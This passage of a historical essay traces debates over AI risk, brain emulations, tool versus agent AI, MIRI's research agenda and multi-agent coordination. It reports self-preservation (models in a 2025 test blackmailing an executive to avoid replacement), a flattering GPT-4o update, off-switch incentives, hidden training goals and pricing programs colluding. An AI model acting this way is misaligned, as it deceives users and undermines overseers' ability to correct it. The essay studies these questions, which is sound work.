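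He also opposed delaying brain research. If politicians held it up until computers were very cheap, he argued, the change would be more sudden, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might take almost every job before anyone else could compete. This argument assumes that governments could slow brain research but not progress in computers. Slowing both would postpone ems without making their arrival more sudden.

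Hanson expected this economy to have many owners, some human and some em. He answered the fear of an em revolt by asking why short people do not kill all the tall people tonight. His answer was that short people have tall friends and would wonder which group was next. He therefore wanted ems to live, lend and trade among ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property. Assadi later made a similar argument about AIs. The argument is stronger for ems, who would remember human lives and might have human relatives. But the friendships Hanson relied on would be scarce if most workers were copies of a few people and thought much faster than everyone else.

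### Copies that act as one

In the 2008 debate, Shulman replied that the first project with cheap ems might pull ahead by using them for research, and that any reliable way to make ems obey would also supply an army. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he explained how competition itself could produce that obedience. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

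People work much better when they are rested and interested. An owner could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the others. Emulations who wanted to stay alive would resist, but at subsistence wages they would lose their hardware to more productive rivals, as the copies of Alice did in Shulman's 2008 example.

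Shulman cited a survey of philosophers to show that some people might accept deletion. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. As he acknowledged, the question concerned a copy that continues the original's life. It did not cover an emulation that dies while its sibling copies live on. He thought others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, especially if another copy would take over their plans.

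The same method could make ems trustworthy. A government could test one em exhaustively, run copies of it briefly and replace them before experience changed their views. It could build a police force this way, perhaps with one officer for every resident. Such a force might uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

Shulman thought superorganisms would also be harder to deter. He imagined two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own people to retaliation. Individuals who care about their own lives would see these losses as a disaster, but a superorganism would regard them as ordinary deletion and replace the dead on new hardware, so the balance between the two powers might not last. His example assumes that the attacker's saved copies survive the retaliation and that enough of the enemy's resources survive the attack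 to be worth capturing.

But copies could also help rivals make peace. Each state would contribute ems to a joint inspection team, housed in a program that both sides could read. The inspectors could send home only short, public messages, and would regularly return to their saved states, forgetting what they had seen. Unlike with human inspectors, each side could then be sure that the other would not learn secrets that would help it attack. If every power joined, the arrangement would become a singleton. Shulman concluded that ems would make a singleton easier to form, increasing the danger of a bad one but reducing the danger of endless competition.

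Hanson was not persuaded. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that evolution and human organisations both produce strong loyalty on a small scale and much less on a large one. A firm's employees, for example, share more aims than a nation's citizens. Even people who agree perfectly about aims may coordinate badly, and when parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values tend to diverge too. Keeping those values the same would be costly. A group that always restarted the same em would also lose what each copy had learned, because there may be no way to merge a million specialists back into one mind.

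Hanson thought property, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains that Shulman described. For example, a brain emulation, or "em", could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. He thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations would become somewhat larger. He feared that the Singularity Institute's obsession with "making a god to rule us all (well)" had distracted Shulman from how ems would really live.

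Hanson's reply is a strong argument against a whole economy merging into one mind, since a uniform workforce would be bad at varied work. It is a weaker argument against a singleton. A government could leave ordinary business to specialists who disagreed with one another and still staff its police and army with copies of one loyal officer. Those jobs need reliability more than invention, and whoever controlled the police and army could decide whether anyone else's contracts were enforced.

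### One dangerous transition or two

Many people who worked on AI risk still thought it would be safer to start with brain emulations, or ems. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported that the vast majority of participants took this view in an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit. She gave the reasons in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She did not expect a world of ems to last, because ems could also do research and would eventually design an AI, so she asked whether they would do it more safely than people.

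Salamon thought brain emulations would probably help make AI safe. If a project had a four-year lead in emulation, like the American lead with the atomic bomb, and its emulated people thought a thousand times as fast as ordinary people, they would have four thousand years of thinking time to work on safety. Computers would also seem slower to them, so they could watch an experimental AI more closely than ordinary people could.

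The ems might not be able to use all that time. Hanson had suggested in 1994 that ems might go mad, or stop learning, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. The project could restart them from saved copies, but each copy would have to relearn the work. The people running the project would also have to want to use its lead for safety. Salamon herself was least sure whether anyone could make ems come first, since better brain scans and models of neurons would also help people build brain-like AI.

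The Singularity Institute discussed the question at a two-day workshop after its 2011 summit. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, quotes its conclusion that humanity should not speed up emulation. The participants reached this conclusion even though they gave only about a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if an AI designed from scratch came first. Their deciding reason was that they thought work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare and making success less likely. They also expected "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular person, to arrive before brain emulations. According to the report, the way these opinions were collected had many shortcomings.

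Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion that the same argument counted against speeding up AI in general, and the institute agreed. He had mostly stopped his own work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, because it seemed to help builders of dangerous AI as much as careful ones. He still saw an advantage in ems, because whoever controlled most of them would already be powerful enough not to rush to build an AI. Another participant answered that ems would give careless projects more thinking time too, so the odds would improve only if a careful group controlled most of the ems. On this view, emulation would make the world safer mainly by putting one group in charge, which Hanson had hoped to avoid.

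In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described developing ems first as two transitions that people would have to survive, the arrival of ems and later the arrival of AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that ems bring a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and AI afterwards brings 20 per cent. The chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, so the total risk is 28 per cent. If going straight to AI carries a 25 per cent risk, it is the better choice, even though ems would have reduced the risk from AI itself to 20 per cent. Developing ems first would be safer only if it reduced the risk from AI to below about 17 per cent.

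The answer changes if AI is much more dangerous. With the workshop's figure of a 14 per cent chance of success without ems, and the same invented 10 per cent risk from ems, the extra transition would be worthwhile if it raised the later chance of success to just 16 per cent. This fits Bostrom's advice, which *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, reports as being that promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that people can learn to control AI unaided.

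Bostrom expected the second transition, from ems to AI, to be less explosive than a direct transition to AI, because ems would already be numerous and fast when AI arrived. But he doubted that ems would be as safe as their supporters hoped. The first profitable ones might be crude copies that could do a job but lacked some of the original person's values, and even a perfect copy of a person might be cruel. Ems might also bring a slower takeoff, which would give people more control but allow more rivals to compete, which Bostrom saw as a disadvantage and Hanson would have welcomed. On balance, Bostrom thought ems would probably make the first transition safer, but he could not say whether this would outweigh the danger of having two.

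Events have largely settled the order in favour of AI. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his book about brain emulations, Hanson said that experienced AI researchers usually told him their field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, with no sign of speeding up. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human ability. But the pace changed, and AI became widely useful while emulation remained far off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. Foresight organised a workshop on emulation as late as 2023 and published *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* about it. The institute worried in 2011 that findings from brain research would leak into AI, but this turned out to matter little because language models did not need detailed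 brain scans.

### Software that only answers questions

Donors had repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-director, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend it. He thought an all-powerful AI built to pursue a "Friendly" goal would go catastrophically wrong more than 90 per cent of the time, even if a hundred experts had checked the theory behind it, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI.

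Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best. The user then decides whether to follow it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the answer. The two programs differ only in this last step, so a programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can choose which to build. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to describe a tool as "wanting" anything, and he saw no reason for it to trick its users. That made it different from what the Singularity Institute called an Oracle, an AI with its own aims that people confine and question.

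Karnofsky had answers to three objections:

- People said that an AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent as it did so. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and come out as a better tool.
- They said that it would need to act in order to gather data. He wanted it to work from the data it had and to explain what more it needed.
- They said that teams racing for power would choose agents. He replied that such teams would ignore theories of Friendliness too, so the world needed security measures to stop them.

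In his last answer, he concedes that building tools is not enough, because somebody also has to prevent others from building agents. That brings back the problem of regulation. A tool also doesn't guarantee a distributed order. If only one government had a program that could work out how to disarm its rivals, it could form a singleton by following the program's instructions.

Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, admitted that it had not answered the point clearly in writing. Yudkowsky did so later that year. He argued that Google Maps seems safe because travel time is easy to define and the user can picture what following a route involves. But a plan to cure a disease or reform an economy might have millions of consequences, more than anyone could read. The program would have to select which ones to mention, and doing this well would require a model of what people care about, which is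 much of the problem of Friendly AI. He saw tools as one of many proposals, and thought that working out whether they were safe required the specialists Karnofsky doubted the world needed.

Yudkowsky was right that people cannot check a plan they don't understand just because a program displays it. If a program recommends an unfamiliar molecule, the user must either trust it or pay for years of tests. His objection is weaker when people ask for small steps and test each one before taking the next, as engineers often do. This is slower, but it gives them the feedback that Karnofsky thought essential.

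### Many services without a master

Drexler (2019) later offered a fuller alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He objected that researchers usually pictured superintelligence as a single mind pursuing a goal, and proposed that they look at how developers produce AI systems and what tasks the systems perform. He called the result "comprehensive AI services". According to Shah's (2019) summary of the report, developers would build an expanding collection of systems for limited tasks, such as translating a text or diagnosing an illness. Some of these services would do AI research, so AI could improve at an accelerating rate without any one system rewriting itself. The collection as a whole might surpass people at everything before anyone built a single agent that could.

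Drexler expected developers to supply agents as one product among many, because customers would want some. But progress would not depend on agents, and people could use other services to design, test and monitor them. This undermines Yudkowsky's picture of a lone AI that far outpaces the rest of the world, because by the time an agent was capable enough to be dangerous, its opponents would already have equally capable services.

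The model makes a singleton less likely only if many parties control the services. A company that owned the best services for research, hacking and weapons design could combine them and get much the same advantage as the owner of one superintelligent mind. Customers may also prefer a single system to many narrow ones that they would have to connect on their own.

### From assistants to agents

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it looked more like Karnofsky's tool than Yudkowsky's self-improving AI. People asked it questions and decided what to do with the answers. It could discuss law, write poems and correct computer code, though nobody had given it a goal to pursue in the world. Karnofsky had been right that very general software could reach the public as a tool.

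He was less right about why a tool would be trustworthy. Google Maps scores routes by a rule that programmers wrote, but a language model's answer comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Training can also teach a model to please its users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had relied too much on users' immediate reactions in training the update. A flattering model can mislead its users without any plan to deceive them.

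Karnofsky was right that executing an action is a separate step after choosing it, but this separation also made it easy for developers to turn the assistants into agents. A programmer can let a model propose a command, have another program execute it, show the model the result and ask for the next command. Volunteers were doing this with GPT-4 within weeks of its release in March 2023. By 2025 the leading companies were selling agents that wrote and tested software or used a web browser for customers. The writer Gwern Branwen had predicted in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, because a person who approves every step slows the work down and because a system that acts can learn from the results.

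Agents soon behaved in some of the ways Yudkowsky had worried about. In a contrived test that Anthropic published in 2025, models controlled the e-mail of a fictional company, and many of them tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace them. No one had programmed them to protect themselves. The test suggests that an agent made from a harmless assistant may not be harmless, though it does not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

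Drexler's model fits part of what happened. Companies sell AI as a service, agents are among their products, and AI does a growing amount of the work of improving AI. Four years after his report, Drexler thought his general account still held up well, though he said language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected. But one general model now does many of the jobs that Shah's summary used as examples of separate services. The jobs differ mainly in the instructions that customers write.

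This makes Shulman's paper more relevant than it might seem, given that ems don't exist. In a January 2010 seminar at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he had applied the idea of superorganisms to intelligent programs in general. A company tests one saved version of a language model, runs huge numbers of copies of it and ends each copy's work when the task is done. The company doesn't need to find a model that will consent to deletion, which was the hardest step for ems. Being alike doesn't make the copies a superorganism, because they have different instructions and may work for competing customers. Hanson's objection also applies, because a copy that starts afresh lacks what the last one learned unless someone saves notes or trains the model again.

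However, copies of the same model are likely to share the same faults. If a company uses one copy to write a program and another to inspect it, both may overlook the same mistake, and both would have any loyalty hidden in the original. The independent checks that Drexler wanted would therefore require models from different developers. Few companies can afford to train the strongest models, so an economy with thousands of AI services may depend on a few models.

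## How the disputes decided what was researched

Researchers who expected a single machine to take over had different problems to solve from those who expected an economy of competing minds. Between about 2012 and 2020, these expectations led to separate research programmes, each with its own staff and funding. Their founders often wrote down which future they were assuming, so readers can check how much of the research follows from that assumption.

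### Getting the first machine right

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein set out the technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Like Yudkowsky, they expected superintelligence to come from a less capable machine that improved itself or built a better successor. The outcome would then depend "entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning" about the changes it made, and there might be no second attempt.

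This belief made Soares and Fallenstein distrust testing. In an experiment they cited, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this trick, and a superintelligence could find stranger ones. They therefore wanted to have a theory of why a machine would behave well before anyone built it. They compared their position to Edgar Allan Poe's, who argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play. No real program can do that, but programmers needed the idea to understand what their shortcuts were approximating.

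The first problem was how a machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself. If each rewrite carries an independent 1 per cent risk of ruining the goals, they have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for reasoning in which the risk would not build up with each rewrite. A mathematical proof is as reliable as its axioms however many steps it contains, so they studied machines that make a change only after proving it safe. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves successors much like itself, which then approve similar successors, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

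Suppose a parent machine acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms, that an action is safe, and it is designing a cleverer child that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The parent cannot work out everything the child will do, or the child would not be cleverer, so it must show in general that whatever the child proves safe will be safe. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that a consistent system of this kind can trust its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove the statement. The parent can therefore trust the child only about actions it has already proved safe itself, which defeats the purpose of building the child. The parent could trust a child with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

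Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around part of this obstacle, but not for machines that reason with probabilities, as any practical machine must. Twelve years later, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results for agents that use probabilities to choose the action with the best expected outcome.

### A copy in the next room

The second problem was what counts as a good decision. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a machine playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The machine cannot affect its copy, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. By that reasoning both defect and get 1. But because they run the same program, they must choose alike, so they can only get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting,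 and cooperating is better.

Soares and Fallenstein asked what should happen if the other player makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time. With these payoffs, if the machine treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, cooperating has an expected value of 1.96 and defecting 1.04. Cooperating remains the better choice as long as the two choices match more than 75 per cent of the time. They left open the harder question of how a machine should recognise such a connection between two programs written in different languages.

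They thought a machine could become superintelligent while using a faulty rule for decisions like these, and could then do serious harm even with good goals. But the problem arises at least as much in a world of many powers, where machines would have to deal with one another. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, studied programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two of these programs meet, Löb's theorem, which is also the obstacle to self-trust, guarantees that they find the proof and cooperate. A program that always defects cannot exploit either of them.

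This result assumed unlimited time to search for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended the mathematics to programs with limited memory and speed. The work gives some support to Yudkowsky's 2008 suggestion that powers might police a treaty by examining one another's source code. The work does not yet apply to neural networks, because nobody can prove much about what a large one will do.

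### Making the override work

Soares and Fallenstein also expected the first version of any machine to contain mistakes, so they wanted a machine that would let its programmers correct it, a property they called "corrigibility". Yudkowsky had decided in 2000 against giving the Sysop's programmers an override, but by 2014 his institute was trying to work out how to build an override that a superintelligence would not interfere with.

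A machine that gets 10 points for finishing its task and 0 for being switched off has an incentive to disable the switch. If its designers offer 20 points for shutting down, it has an incentive to press the switch itself. Armstrong suggested adjusting the reward so that both outcomes always have the same expected value. The machine then gains nothing by interfering with the switch, but it also has no incentive to repair the switch if it breaks. Soares and Fallenstein considered his proposal only a partial solution.

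MIRI's researchers chose corrigibility partly because people could not leave the problem to a machine that might try to deceive them. By contrast, an early AI would have its own reasons to improve computer vision, since seeing better would help it do almost anything. This argument depends on rapid self-improvement, but not on only one machine achieving it. If ten companies each built a self-improving AI, all ten AIs would need stable goals and working off switches. MIRI's agenda therefore follows less closely from the belief in a singleton than from the belief that people will have little chance to correct early mistakes.

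Readers of the 2013 paper questioned whether the work was relevant. One thought there might be ten billion equally likely ways to model a future AI, which would make research on any one of them almost worthless. He compared the paper to a study of how to stop the Chinese economy from changing itself for the worse. He preferred to help sensible people into positions of influence while waiting to see what advanced AI looked like. Yudkowsky answered that everyone has to start somewhere, and that a precise failure shows researchers what they still don't understand.

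In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, an online discussion of the 2014 document, one reader objected, much as Goertzel had, that safety and capability have to develop together. Both objections assume a takeoff slow enough to leave time for studying early machines, so the dispute over takeoff speed was also about whether this kind of research could be useful at all.

### Describing a world that nobody controls

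Hanson expected no single project to win, so he studied what the winners and losers would do next. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on brain emulations, he tried to predict their society in detail using ordinary social science. His 2015 outline includes cooling, wages, retirement, clans, law, mating and swearing. Most of the predictions depend on competition, so the chapters on labour and business would be largely irrelevant if a singleton fixed wages or restricted copying.

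He wanted to predict this society before judging it, and devoted only a small part of the book to policy. That makes the book more useful to people who disagree with him, because they can reject his tolerance of subsistence wages and still use his reasons for expecting them. But the detail can also mislead. If a prediction has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent.

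In May 2015 Hanson sent a proposal for a similar study, of AI that people build from ordinary software, to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky helped to lead, funded the study in June 2016. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* gives the period as 25 May 2016 to 24 May 2019 and the cost as $264,525. Most of the money paid for a quarter of Hanson's time in term, half his summers, and a research assistant. Open Philanthropy added $12,910 in July 2017, for a total of $277,435, when the university raised its charge for releasing him from teaching.

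Hanson proposed a study based on the explicit strategic assumption that human-level AI would come from a steady accumulation of software tools and that "no one actor dominates" making or using them. In the first year he would collect models of what software costs to write, test and adapt. In the second he would apply them to AI near the human level, and in the third he would publish the results. He expected the arrival of such AI to be easier to forecast than that of brain emulations, because half an emulated brain is worth almost nothing, whereas software well below human ability is already useful.

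In 2020 Hanson and Keller Scholl published a study of automation in 832 American occupations from 1999 to 2019. They found no sign yet of a revolution in the pattern or quantity of automation, and increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. The result fits Hanson's view that change is steady, but the data end before language models became widely useful.

### From governance to many machines

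In 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the governance programme at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. The first of its three parts covers the technology, including how fast it is improving and which resources matter most. The second covers politics, such as whether a few companies will dominate the industry and whether states will race. The third covers the institutions people should want in the end. Dafoe treated the choice between a singleton and a distributed order as a partly empirical question. He listed the facts about markets, armies and verification that would help to answer it, but did not take a side.

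His agenda covered many of the problems in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, but called for a different kind of specialist to work on them. A mathematician can show that enmity makes a race more dangerous, but working out how governments might reduce that enmity takes someone who knows about export controls or the history of arms treaties.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger went further in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They sorted research by how many people give instructions and how many AIs carry them out:

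| | One AI | Many AIs |
|---|---|---|
| One person or group | An assistant obeys its user | A company directs a fleet of agents |
| Many people or groups | Several governments share one system | Rival companies and states each use their own systems |

They expected companies to work hard on the first case, because customers will not pay for an AI that ignores them. They therefore argued that researchers worried about human extinction should focus more on the last case, which no company has much reason to solve. In terms of the old dispute, they were asking people who had prepared for a single machine to prepare for many.

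An experiment by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, also published in 2020, shows why it is not enough for each AI system to obey its owner. The researchers let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. Each program made money for its owner, as intended, but customers paid more.

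In December 2020 Dafoe, Edward Hughes of DeepMind and others proposed a field of "cooperative AI". They wanted machines that could understand other agents, communicate with them, make credible commitments and support shared institutions. A foundation for this research started in 2021 with $15 million. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and many colleagues described three ways groups of AIs could do harm. The AIs might fail to coordinate even though they share a goal, fight because their goals conflict, or cooperate when people need them to compete, as the pricing programs did.

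"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" lists seven causes of harm, including two that Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about for years: selection pressure and the difficulty of making binding commitments. The third kind of harm it describes, collusion, is a problem for anyone who relies on competition between AIs for safety, because techniques that help AIs keep the peace may also help them collude. By 2026 this research had spread into law and political economy, where Salib and Goldstein were asking which rights and institutions might keep a world of many AIs peaceful.

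### Counting sudden jumps

The takeoff dispute led to a third kind of research, which looked for evidence that both sides might accept. In 2013, Yudkowsky had called for explicit growth models that historical evidence could refute. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) studied how often technologies have made sudden, large advances. The investigators chose the question partly because it was "a source of disagreement". One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, later led the work on Plan A.

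According to Discover, AI Impacts received some of Elon Musk's money through the Future of Life Institute and offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. The group collected around ninety suggestions and completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. For each record, it asked how many years ahead of the earlier trend the new figure had arrived. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The group also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to count as a real break.

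| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 100 years and clearly a break |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

The ten events in the last column include the first pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons, which delivered about seven thousand years of progress in explosive power for a given weight. AI Impacts treated the figures, including the twelve trends in 38, as a rough upper limit because it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

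Most jumps were in measures not closely tied to the technology's purpose. Sixteen trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six tracked how well a product did its job, and these contained two jumps, neither as large as a century of progress. This favours the view that useful technology usually improves in small steps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 about five times as heavy as any before it, which lost money for years and never filled its holds.

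The ship also shows that whether a leap counts as continuous depends on the curve people expect. It was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if they were following an accelerating curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Warship sizes had followed such a curve quite closely. Someone who expects AI to speed up in this way could therefore truthfully call an enormous leap continuous.

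Gradual progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes became steadily faster after 1903, but none could break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to cross nonstop, in 1919, was roughly four times as fast as the best liner. AI might likewise improve for years without taking over research, then take it over quickly once it could do the last tasks that needed a person.

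The two AI cases gave little support to the expectation of sudden leaps. Ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump equal to more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's result in image recognition was not such a jump either, though only two earlier years of that competition were available for comparison. These results do not show whether one project could get far ahead of the others.

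### Money, skills and deep learning

Strategic beliefs explain why these researchers thought their work was important, but not always why they did it. Hanson's tenure let him write his book on ems without a grant, but he told his funders that without money for the second project he would probably work on something else. Open Philanthropy did not think his scenario was necessarily the most likely one, and worried that in hindsight it might look foreseeably improbable. It supported him because he already had a plan and relevant expertise, and was filling a gap.

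In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research, and in 2017 it promised another $3.75 million over three years. A funder unsure which future to expect had reason to pay for work on several. Its money helps explain how large each programme became, but not why people disagreed.

Researchers' skills also affected what they worked on. Hanson noted in his proposal that he had spent nine years writing AI software and sixteen as a professor of economics, which mostly concerns worlds with many independent actors. MIRI recruited people good at mathematics and gave them problems in logic. Yudkowsky had joked about this in his 1998 parody. The influence could run in either direction, since people may also learn a subject because their beliefs make it important.

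Soares and Fallenstein said they also chose problems on which people could make progress immediately and which few others were studying. They called program verification, the checking of software by mathematical proof, absolutely crucial but left it out because many researchers already worked on it. Their list is therefore not a ranking of what they thought mattered most.

Deep learning changed what was researched more than any argument did. MIRI's 2014 agenda hardly discusses neural networks. Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote a second agenda for MIRI, with eight research areas on machines that learn from data. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk from the same year, discusses systems whose actions people cannot easily evaluate and systems that face situations unlike their training. Two of the main researchers on the second agenda left in 2017. Although nobody had refuted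 the case for the work, MIRI did little more of it because the people who wanted to do it had gone.

In 2017, Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human preferences. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the better one, and after about 900 choices a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT. The method appealed to people who feared one dominant system, people who expected a distributed order, and companies that wanted a better product, so it spread while the strategic dispute remained unsettled.

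MIRI returned to strategy in January 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It thought that alignment research, including its own mathematical work, was going too slowly to succeed in time. It still believed that the first superintelligence would determine the future.

### What critics make of the history

Tom Adamczewski, in *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019), noticed that the early case for the field relied on a sudden takeoff and a decisive advantage for one system. Many researchers later gave up one or both of these beliefs but kept treating AI as a top priority, for reasons that nobody had yet set out at comparable length. This suggests that the original strategic beliefs influenced their priorities less than people had said, though the researchers were not necessarily being irrational, since a conclusion can have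 more than one good argument.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer a more hostile explanation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the pursuit of general AI to a family of ideas that includes transhumanism and Extropianism, and connect those ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They think the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction both divert attention from the people AI is harming now. They want developers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

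Their practical point, which resembles those of Karnofsky and Drexler, is a reasonable objection to building a machine that is supposed to do everything. But a shared ideology does not fully explain what researchers chose to study. Hanson and Yudkowsky came from the same mailing list and read many of the same books, yet Hanson studied wages and Yudkowsky studied proofs.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked at how the field reproduces itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another because the same community decides which questions matter, trains people to work on them and judges the results. This fits the record rather well, since LessWrong published MIRI's drafts and supplied many of their readers, and Open Philanthropy's staff shared much of the same background. Their argument helps explain why a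 disagreement between a few people on a blog shaped research for so long, though it cannot show whether either side was right.

### Questions both camps neglected

At first, neither camp paid much attention to machines whose goals nobody had written. Programmers do not write a trained network's aims, nor does the network copy them from one person, as a brain emulation would. Soares and Fallenstein came close to the problem with the example of an AI that learns from pictures of happy people and then fills the world with smiling puppets. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a network might do well in training while pursuing a goal other than the intended one, which would show only in new circumstances. How to find out what such a system is trying to do became one of the field's main questions about twenty years after it began.

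Researchers on both sides also said little about a world with a handful of AI companies, which is neither a singleton nor a market of many equals. These companies may share one supplier of chips, depend on a few governments and copy one another's methods. Theories of a singleton skip this period, and Hanson's kind of economics tends to assume there are enough competitors to keep each one in check. With only a handful of companies, competition law, liability for accidents and control of a company's own leaders all matter a great deal. Dafoe listed such an oligopoly as a possibility in 2018, but people on the mailing lists had mostly ignored it.

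Researchers paid the least attention to people with no property and no say. Hanson advised his readers in 1994 to spread their investments before ems arrived. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of all wealth, so they have almost nothing to invest. Coherent extrapolated volition would give them equal weight, but only after somebody else had decided to build the machine and switch it on. Neither camp started a research programme on how billions of people could take part in that decision.
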